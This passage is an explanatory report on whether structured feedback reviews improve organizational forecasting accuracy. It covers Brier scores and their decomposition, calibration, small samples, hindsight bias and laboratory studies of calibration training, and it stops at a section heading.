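# Do structured feedback reviews improve organizational forecasting accuracy?

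## What a feedback review is and how forecasts are scored

Intelligence agencies estimate whether a government will fall, central banks project inflation, and companies predict how much a new product will sell or when a factory will open. Many of these organizations also tell their staff to learn from the difference between their forecasts and what happened. A structured feedback review is a set procedure for doing this, in which the organization records forecasts in advance, compares them with outcomes and returns the results to the forecasters. Reviews may not improve later forecasts, because people can complete the procedure without learning anything. Forecasts can also improve for unrelated reasons, so finding out whether reviews help requires a clear definition of a review and a way to score forecasts.

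### The four steps

A review starts with a forecast written down before the events it predicts. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) proposes scoring the estimates of U.S. intelligence agencies by having analysts log their main statements in a central database whenever they submit a report. People who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, therefore advises in a 2025 guide that each team member log a prediction before the decision and before the group has settled on a view.

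The forecast also needs a probability. Analysts often prefer words, which are imprecise. Friedman and Zeckhauser read the scale in U.S. intelligence reports as putting "likely" at roughly 65%, while people in 20 studies took it to mean about 69% on average. They suggest letting analysts keep the word in the published report and attach a number to it for internal use.

Next, someone has to establish what happened. This is easy only if the forecaster set the resolution criteria in advance, meaning the rule that decides whether the event occurred. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a prediction that Syria's Bashar al-Assad "will likely be deposed from power soon". If he had gone into exile two years later, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether the analyst was right. A deadline, such as 31 December 2015, would have settled the question. Such vagueness is common. *Accuracy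 of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined the work of a Canadian intelligence unit and found that about 20% of the forecasts with a number attached had no clear outcome.

Then the organization scores the forecasts and returns the scores to the forecasters. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in 2014 that U.S. intelligence agencies did neither systematically. The agencies graded the reasoning in their reports and held post-mortems after conspicuous failures. Post-mortems may explain failures, but they can't show how often an agency is right, because people rarely hold them when an estimate proves correct.

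### What the forecaster gets back

The simplest feedback is outcome feedback, which tells forecasters only what happened. For example, an analyst who gave a coup a 20% chance learns that there was a coup. This feedback takes little effort to provide, because the news often reports the outcome. But one coup does not show that 20% was the wrong number, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

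Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that things a forecaster calls 70% likely occur about 70% of the time. Calibration feedback pools many forecasts, because a single outcome can't reveal a pattern of overconfidence, and shows forecasters how often their statements at each level of confidence proved true. In an early example from the U.S. Weather Bureau, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) presents a table of 85 rain forecasts sorted by the stated chance of rain. It rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 40% of the time when it was 60% to 79%. These forecasts were overconfident, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

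Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, gave some people calibration feedback and others feedback on discrimination, which they call resolution. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, combined calibration feedback with an overall accuracy score and called this performance feedback.

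An after-action review, or debrief, is a structured discussion after an event. The U.S. Army, in *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), divides it into four parts: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what was right or wrong with it, and how to do the task differently next time. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours. The guide warns leaders not to turn the review into a critique, on the grounds that soldiers remember more of what they work out for themselves. The Army still uses these reviews and announced a circular on them in *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026). Commanders use the findings to plan the next exercise.

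Soldiers can hold a debrief without a probability or even a forecast. They compare what they did with a plan and a standard, and look for causes in a single case. Calibration feedback covers many cases but doesn't identify causes. An organization could use both, and the Behavioural Insights Team's suggested "calibration debriefs", in which a team asks which of its calls were off and by how much, roughly combine the two. Still, good evidence that debriefs work is not necessarily evidence that scoring works, or vice versa.

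### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared differences for the event and for its absence, which doubles all these numbers, and some papers still use that scale.

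Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and every other number also does worse than 0.21. If the gap were not squared, saying 70% would score 0.42 on average and saying 100% would score 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, rejects the plain gap for this reason. Brier, in 1950, also wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to study the scoring system instead of the weather.

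### Splitting the score into three parts

A single number does not show what went wrong. The usual remedy is to split it:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the events. If a share *b* of them happened, uncertainty equals *b* × (1 − *b*), which peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen and falls to zero when all or none do. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the squared difference between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall, averaged over all the forecasts. It is subtracted because more discrimination is better. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged in the same way.

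Suppose a forecaster calls ten events 90% likely, of which six happen, and ten others 30% likely, of which three happen. The 90% forecasts contribute 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the 30% forecasts contribute 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10. The total is 5.40 over twenty forecasts, an average of 0.27. A person who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better, even though the forecaster could tell the more likely events from the less likely ones.

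Nine of the twenty events happened, so the overall rate is 45% and uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Events given a 90% forecast happened 60% of the time, and those given a 30% forecast happened 30% of the time. Both rates are 15 points from 45%, so discrimination is 0.15² = 0.0225. The 30% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so all of the calibration error comes from the 90% forecasts. Those were off by 30 points and make up half of the total, so the calibration error is 0.30² ÷ 2 = 0.045.

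| Forecasts for twenty events, nine of which happen | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (six happen), ten at 30% (three happen) | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.045 | 0.27 |
| The same, with 90% restated as 60% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 50% for everything | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 45% for everything | 0.2475 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Ten at 90% (nine happen), ten at 0% (none happen) | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.045 |

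Restating the 90% calls as 60% lowers the score to 0.225. This corrects calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the same events are still in the same two groups. The correction also relies on hindsight, and the assumption that 60% of the next batch of 90% calls will come true is only a reasonable guess. Matching the bottom row requires information about which events will happen, which relabeling can't provide.

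*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more plainly as differences between whole scores. Calibration error is how much the forecaster's score would fall if the forecasts were recalibrated (0.27 − 0.225 = 0.045). Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always stating the overall rate (0.2475 − 0.225 = 0.0225). For comparison, the Canadian intelligence unit scored 0.074 (0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016), with discrimination of 0.182 and calibration error of 0.016.

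Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. The forecasts in the fourth row of the table are perfectly calibrated but useless, like those of the meteorologist in Friedman and Zeckhauser's article who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains one day in ten. Trying to improve calibration can also make forecasts worse overall. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) compared ways of correcting the probabilities that image-labeling programs attach to their answers. On one set of pictures, one correction cut calibration error by about 86% but more than doubled the Brier score, because it lost so much discrimination. The share of correct labels fell from 95% to 89%. A person could plausibly do something similar by moving their forecasts toward the middle of the scale after an embarrassing calibration report.

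The split has weak points, which matter most for organizations that forecast many kinds of events. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the classic version assumes forecasts about one class of event, such as rain. Otherwise the overall rate means little. Suppose the ten 30% calls among the twenty forecasts are reworded as their opposites, so that "30% likely to pass" becomes "70% likely to fail". Seven of those ten now happen. The forecasters' beliefs and the Brier score of 0.27 are unchanged, but the overall rate is now 65%, uncertainty drops to 0.2275, and discrimination drops to 0.0025, a ninth of what it was. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the terms over the different ways of ordering the alternatives.

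A more common problem is that calibration is hard to measure from a small number of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who calls ten unrelated events 90% likely will see eight or fewer happen about a quarter of the time. Six or fewer, as in the example, should happen only about once in eighty tries, so luck probably doesn't explain that result. Where forecasts take many different values, someone also has to decide which to group together. Small changes in the grouping can shift the measured calibration, though *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that this matters less with more data. Statisticians agree on what the three terms mean but, according to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), still debate their exact form. A small difference in calibration error between two short lists of forecasts is therefore weak evidence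 of a real difference in calibration.

### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts are numbers, such as a growth rate, a cost or a completion date. Suppose an office predicts how long five projects will take. Four run over, by one, two, three and five weeks, and the fifth finishes a week early. The bias is the average error with the signs kept, so these forecasts were two weeks too short on average. The root mean squared error, the usual measure of the typical size of an error, is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is √((1 + 4 + 9 + 25 + 1) ÷ 5) = √8, or about 2.8 weeks. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the five-week miss contributes 25 of the 40 in the sum.

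The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, in this case 8 = 4 + 4. If the office had added two weeks to every forecast, its root mean squared error would have fallen from 2.8 to 2. This correction resembles restating 90% as 60%. It is easy once somebody has kept the record, but it doesn't make the office better at telling which project will overrun. A plot of forecasts against outcomes shows the difference between bias and scatter. CAWCR's *Common Verification Methods*, an Australian guide to checking weather forecasts, plots forecast wind speeds against observed ones, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. A biased forecaster's points lie mostly on one side of the line, while an unbiased but inaccurate forecaster's points scatter widely on both sides.

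Forecasters can also state a range. In Bolger and Önkal-Atay's *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value with a given probability. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% ranges. If the office had allowed two weeks either side of each prediction and called that an 80% range, the ranges would have contained the outcomes of three projects out of five. Ranges that are too narrow show overconfidence, and ranges that are too wide show underconfidence. The width of the ranges also needs checking, because someone could reach 80% with uninformative ranges by making eight extremely wide and two extremely narrow.

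### Why a better score does not show learning

A team's Brier score can improve just because the events it forecasts become more predictable. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, the best possible forecaster of coin tosses says 50% each time and averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace says one in 13 each time and averages about 0.071. (Their article prints 0.077, which is 1/13, but the score is 1/13 × 12/13.) If a team made the best possible forecasts throughout but switched from coins to cards during a year of reviews, its score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.07, and it would appear to have learned a great deal.

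Real questions can become easier or harder over time, so forecasters' scores can change even if their skill does not. In an experiment by Onkal and Muradoglu, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies on the Istanbul stock exchange for four weeks, spreading probability across six ranges. Median calibration error fell from 0.078 in the first week to 0.029 in the last for the group with the fullest feedback, and from 0.061 to 0.035 for the control group, which got only the closing prices. By the end, the groups' calibration did not differs significantly. Error did not fall steadily, and in the second week it jumped above 0.36 in all three groups. For comparison, the researchers also scored an imaginary forecaster who gave all six ranges equal probability every week. This forecaster's error fell from 0.079 to 0.057 because the actual price changes had moved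 closer to an even spread across the ranges.

Subtracting uncertainty from the score, as Onkal and Muradoglu also did, removes only some of this. Uncertainty was lowest in the second week, yet that week's adjusted scores were still by far the worst of the four.

The better tool is a benchmark, a forecast of the same events by a simple model or an outside group. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes is a crude benchmark, and the Bank of England's economists have far better ones for judging their own forecasts. If a team improves relative to a sensible benchmark over time, easier questions are no longer a good explanation. This holds even if staff choose safer questions because they know they are being scored, since the benchmark is scored on the same questions.

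A benchmark doesn't show why a team improved. The team may have hired better people, bought better data or had more practice. It may also have improved partly by luck, since an organization that starts reviews after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whatever it does. Ruling out these explanations requires a control group of similar forecasters, ideally assigned at random, who answer the same questions over the same period without the review. Onkal and Muradoglu assigned their students at random, and the groups differed in overall accuracy by the fourth week, which is better evidence for the fuller feedback than any group's own progress. But their control group also saw the closing prices, so the design cannot separate the effect of learning from outcomes from the effect of practice.

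## Why comparing predictions with outcomes may fail to teach

An organization may learn little from comparing forecasts with outcomes, even if it logs every forecast and scores it honestly. It may have too few forecasts to tell error from bad luck, or learn the outcomes so late that conditions have changed. Some forecasts also alter the events they describe, and people can explain away even a clear result.

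### Too few forecasts

Suppose an analyst calls twenty events 90% likely and fifteen of them happen. That looks like overconfidence. To see how easily luck could produce it, assume that the analyst is perfectly calibrated and that the events are unrelated. The chance of exactly *k* misses in *n* forecasts is then

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(*n*−*k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* forecasts miss. With twenty forecasts, the chance of no misses is 12.2%. One miss has a chance of 27.0%, two 28.5%, three 19.0% and four 9.0%. These add up to 95.7%, which leaves 4.3% for five or more misses. So a well-calibrated analyst would do this badly about 4% of the time. For seven right out of ten, the same sum gives 7%.

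Those figures are the risk of a false alarm, but an organization also needs to know how often it would miss real overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that political experts are right about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident. Suppose a reviewer flags a forecaster as overconfident only when a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often the reviewer would catch an expert who fits Tetlock's description.

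| 90% forecasts settled | Correct forecasts that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the forecaster is calibrated | Chance of an alarm if the forecaster is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or fewer | 0.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 35% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4.3% | 76% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer | 4.2% | 94% |

A board that settles five such forecasts a year would probably need about four years to notice an error of 20 points. Smaller errors take much longer to notice. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, the board has only a 37% chance of noticing the error from twenty forecasts.

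The board should still consider its record even if it doesn't pass the 5% test. Seven right out of ten is nearly five times as probable from a forecaster who is right 70% of the time as from a calibrated one, who is right 90% of the time (26.7% against 5.7%). If most experts are overconfident, that is further reason to suspect overconfidence here. Either mistake would raise the expected Brier score by 0.04. Restating 90% as 70% raises it from 0.09 to 0.13 if the forecaster was calibrated, and keeping 90% raises it from 0.21 to 0.25 if the true rate was 70%. The board should therefore make the correction if it thinks overconfidence is the more likely explanation, though it may be wrong.

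Comparing predictions with outcomes may teach less when the events are related. Ten forecasts that depend on the same election tend to succeed or fail together, so their outcomes may provide little more information than the outcome of one.

Organizations often plot how frequently events happened against the stated probability, and readers can mistake chance variation for a pattern. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) adds "consistency bars" to these charts, which show how far the observed rates would vary by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. For ten forecasts at 90%, a bar that includes the result at least 95% of the time has to run from seven right to ten right.

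An organization could also enlarge its sample by scoring every judgment in its reports. Abbot Smith, who helped produce U.S. National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the intelligence agencies, tried this and gave up. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, written around 1969, he reckons that nearly twenty years of estimates held at least 25,000 judgments. Most were so easy that he compares the resulting score to a major league team's batting average against amateurs. Scoring only the important judgments makes the sample small again, and people disagree about which ones are important. Smith adds that senior readers tend to judge the whole output by two or three estimates that mattered to them.

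### Late answers and changing conditions

An office that issues a five-year forecast every year will have issued five before it can compare the first with the outcome. After that it gets one result a year, but each concerns a forecast made five years earlier, perhaps by people who have left. Successive forecasts also overlap by four years, so a single recession can throw off several in a row.

Forecasters can wait most of a career to learn whether they were right. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers could not score all of these forecasts until 2022, and some questions about nuclear war will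 stay open until 2097. Only three countries on the list changed status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, which leaves three events from which to learn which countries go nuclear.

One remedy is to ask short-range questions as stand-ins for long-range ones. Tetlock and colleagues give this some support. Specialists on nuclear proliferation beat other forecasters, while specialists on border changes did not, and accuracy on the border questions fell faster as the forecast period grew longer. Short-range results may therefore be a clue to long-range ones. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein write that finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman thinks this leads to overconfidence,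 because people carry the confidence they have earned on one kind of task over to another.

Lessons also go out of date. The office in the last section could cut its root mean squared error from 2.8 weeks to 2 by adding two weeks to every forecast. But if it then hires better contractors and its projects start to finish two weeks earlier than the uncorrected forecasts, with the same scatter, its error would be 4.5 weeks with the correction and 2.8 without it.

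Something similar could have happened with Soviet missiles. Smith concedes that the U.S. agencies overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have in service around 1961. Later estimates of the same force were too low. An analyst who learned from the first error to lower their estimates would have made the second error larger. Smith does not say that anyone did this, but a review held in 1962 could easily have recommended it.

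A longer record reduces the influence of luck, but it also includes older forecasts, which may have been made under different conditions. At five forecasts a year, collecting forty takes eight years. The only way to ease this problem is to resolve more forecasts each year.

Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. In 1997 Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5% over ten years and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better Brier scores, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year questions. If a nuclear war had started before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Reviewing the forecasts against what actually happened would have led everyone to lower their estimates, whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

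### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a safety office issues ten warnings, each putting the chance of an accident at 80%. Managers act on five and prevent any accidents. They ignore the other five, and four accidents happen. The office was well calibrated, but only four accidents followed its ten warnings. If it concludes that it was overconfident and lowers its forecasts to 40%, managers may stop acting on its warnings.

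Smith describes the same puzzle in intelligence analysis. Analysts give an event a 60% chance, the government changes its policy because of their estimate, and the event doesn't happen. He leaves open whether the estimate was right.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating a condition, such as "if we do nothing". But if the organization then does something, nobody can check whether the forecast was right. Smith notes that many estimates predicted how other countries would respond to steps the United States never took. Leaving such forecasts out keeps the scoring fair, but it also removes every warning that people acted on, and those may have been the office's most useful work.

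Acting on a bad forecast can also make it look good. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like this "wicked" because experience in them teaches the wrong thing. Similarly, if a company predicts weak sales for a product and cuts its advertising, the cut may cause weak sales, and the forecast would still score well in a review.

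### Hindsight

People also misread outcomes, because knowing what happened changes how they see the past. The classic evidence is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), which reports three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first, participants read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that reported one of four possible outcomes as true. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. All participants then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

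Participants who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Participants who read no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across his materials, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts participants considered important. On a seven-point scale, people who read of a British victory rated the importance of the British officers' hard-won caution at 5.8, compared with 4.3 among people who read no ending and 4.1 among those who read of a Gurkha victory.

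This may not be a mistake. As Fischhoff points out, someone who learns who won a war may reasonably conclude the winner had been stronger. His other two experiments address this objection. In one, 80 students read an outcome and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Either the participants did not notice the effect or they could not undo it.

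A further study, by Fischhoff and Beyth, is closer to an organizational review. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events on the trips. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many of the events they had rated very unlikely did happen, but almost none of the events they remembered rating that way did. Because they forgot how much the outcomes had differed from their forecasts, they had little reason to change how they forecast. Managers misremember their own results in similar ways.

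Hindsight bias may be less dependable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replication studies, lists three replications of the 1975 paper. A 2021 replication repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Replications in 2024 and 2025, which also looked at symptoms of depression, failed. The success of the large 2021 study makes it likely that the bias is real, but its size in any particular meeting is uncertain.

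Recording forecasts in advance keeps people from misremembering their predictions, as they did in the Nixon study, but it does less to stop hindsight from changing how they judge the evidence. Staff at a review will still tend to see the clues that pointed to the actual outcome as the important ones, and may blame a colleague for missing what nobody could have picked out. Recording the reasons along with the number would help, since reviewers could see which clues people had weighed at the time.

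### Almost right, or wrong only on timing

Even when the record is clear, forecasters can argue about what it means. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* covers studies in which Tetlock followed political experts as their predictions came true or failed, and looked at how far those who "get it wrong" relied on what he calls belief-system defenses. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two of these defenses: the predicted outcome almost happened, or it will happen eventually and the expert was wrong only about the timing. An expert who predicted that a province would secede can point to a narrow referendum defeat, or to the next referendum. Experts can also excuse a failed forecast that began "all else equal," because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

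These defenses are sometimes correct. A narrow referendum defeat, for example, is some evidence that secession had a substantial chance. But people apply the defenses selectively. Few experts whose forecast came true will volunteer that it nearly didn't. In discussing scholars who disagree about long-range forecasting, Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar double standard, in which people ask whether they must believe an inconvenient fact but only whether they can believe a convenient one.

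A deadline limits how far forecasters can argue that they were wrong only about timing, and the argument that they were "almost right" can be tested. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts as if certain events had turned out differently. When they treated Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over other forecasters barely changed. When they supposed that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had all seceded, the specialists on borders still had no significant advantage. An organization could rescore its own near misses and near hits the same way. If a forecaster's standing stays about the same after both, what almost happened doesn't matter to the assessment. Otherwise, the record contains too little evidence to judge the forecaster either way.

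### When feedback does build skill

People in some jobs do learn from experience, often very well. Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors in judgment, and Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

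Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Traders who pick individual stocks don't meet the first condition, because any useful public information is already in the price. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

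Forecasting tomorrow's rain satisfies those conditions and avoids most of the obstacles above. A forecaster who makes one forecast a day can check 365 a year, so even a probability she uses one day in nine comes up about forty times. She learns the outcome the next day, and it is hard to dispute. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, and the physics stays the same from year to year, even if the climate slowly shifts. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth uses the meteorologist as his example of a "kind" domain, the opposite of a wicked one. Weather forecasters' good calibration, which a later section covers, fits this account. But skill at one forecasting task doesn't necessarily extend to a similar one. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters do better on temperature and rain than on hail.

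Most of the forecasts that boards and ministries care about offer less favorable conditions for learning, but Kahneman and Klein probably go too far when they treat long-term political forecasting as nearly hopeless. In later work by Tetlock and colleagues, proliferation specialists forecast more accurately than other participants over horizons of up to 25 years, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a benchmark based on how often countries actually went nuclear, which forecasters could not have known in advance. The evidence is thin, because the two surveys included only fifteen specialists and three countries that changed status. On borders, specialists did slightly worse than everyone else, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Still, the results suggest that some slow-moving political questions offer valid cues.

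The two conditions apply mainly to discrimination. Calibration should be easier to teach, since even a trader with no useful cues could learn to say 50% if the picks he was 90% sure of beat the market only half the time. That requires only enough forecasts, a fairly stable environment and a willingness to believe the numbers. Kahneman's experience suggests that the willingness may be the hardest of these to obtain. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his confidence in each new case stayed as strong as before.

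## Laboratory experiments on which kinds of feedback work

Laboratory experiments can avoid most of the obstacles that keep organizations from learning. Researchers can ask hundreds of questions whose answers they already know, report results within minutes, and compare people who got feedback with people who didn't. If feedback did nothing under these conditions, it would probably do little for a ministry that learns the outcomes of only five forecasts a year. In most experiments, calibration feedback makes people less overconfident, often after one or two reports. It rarely improves their discrimination, and a correction learned on one set of questions can be wrong for the next.

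### Intensive calibration training

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the best-known attempt to teach calibration. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people, and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. After each session of 200 questions, they received a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with a researcher. They did not learn the right answer to any question. Two experiments, one of eleven sessions and one of three, trained 24 people in total.

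The participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first report. One report may have been enough because it covered so many answers. If someone is right 65% of the time, luck typically moves the share of correct answers by about 15 points over ten questions, 6 points over 55 and 3 points over 200. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training, which left them little to correct.

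Benson and Önkal tested feedback on real forecasts by having participants predict the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions, with feedback before the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration and made participants less likely to state probabilities that were too high. The improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions. By then participants had seen two reports covering 110 forecasts. The first report, on 55 forecasts, may have been too noisy or too unfamiliar to act on.

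Participants whose outcome feedback was a list of their predictions, their probabilities and the final scores hardly improved. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, note that this group's bias shrank but its Brier score and calibration got worse over the four weeks. Every group received outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the list helped, hurt or did nothing. Feedback on discrimination did little more than the list.

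Some of the measured gain may not reflect learning. People who received scores switched from probabilities such as 73% to round ones such as 70%, and those who got feedback on calibration or discrimination also used fewer distinct probabilities. Rarely used probabilities inflate measured calibration error because each one rests on only a few outcomes, so a forecaster who rounds can look better calibrated without predicting the games any better.

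Feedback also seems to help people who forecast ranges. Earlier attempts to reduce overconfidence with feedback had often failed, but Bolger and Önkal-Atay predicted that suitable feedback would work under favorable conditions. They tested this on time series, which are quantities recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales. Legerstee and Franses (2011) review this research in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* and report that feedback on performance did improve the ranges. Ranges are easier to correct than most forecasts, because someone whose 80% ranges contain only half of the outcomes knows to widen them.

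### Better calibration without better knowledge

Calibration feedback gives people information about their own confidence but not about the subject they are judging. Stone and Opel (2000) tested this difference in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who had not studied art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how an earlier group had done. After 45 minutes of training, the students judged another 100 slides.

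Stone and Opel randomly assigned the students to three groups. Students in the first group each saw a graph of their own calibration and spent a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised them, where appropriate, to avoid extreme probabilities. The second group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, a form of environmental feedback. The control group did an unrelated task. The table shows each group's results before and after. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative number means underconfidence.

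| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Discrimination, hard slides | Brier score, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback (29 students) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture (30 students) | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither (25 students) | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

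Calibration feedback nearly halved overconfidence on the hard slides and left discrimination about the same. The lecture greatly improved discrimination on the hard slides, and the share of correct answers rose from 57% to 71%. But the students' average confidence rose from about 75% to about 90%, so they remained just as overconfident. On the easy slides, their overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented its rules as reliable, so the students reasonably but wrongly concluded that they had learned a great deal.

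Calibration feedback looks less effective when measured by Brier scores. On the hard slides, students given calibration feedback did not improve significantly more than the control group, but those given the lecture did. The calibration group averaged 0.259 on those slides after feedback, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time, while the lecture group averaged 0.233. This suggests that an organization whose staff know little about a subject would gain more from teaching them about it than from scoring their forecasts. Doing both would be better still, since staff who learn more without seeing their scores may become overconfident.

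Studies of numerical forecasts have had similar results. Legerstee and Franses report that *Does Feedback Improve the Accuracy of Recurrent Judgmental Forecasts?* (Remus, O'Connor and Griggs, 1996) found that telling people how accurate their forecasts had been worked no better than showing them the outcomes. Telling people how they were using the available information did not help either. Information about the series, such as its statistical properties or a model's forecast, improved accuracy in all four studies that Legerstee and Franses cite. Accuracy feedback may add little because a measure such as root mean squared error doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

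### What people learn from outcomes alone

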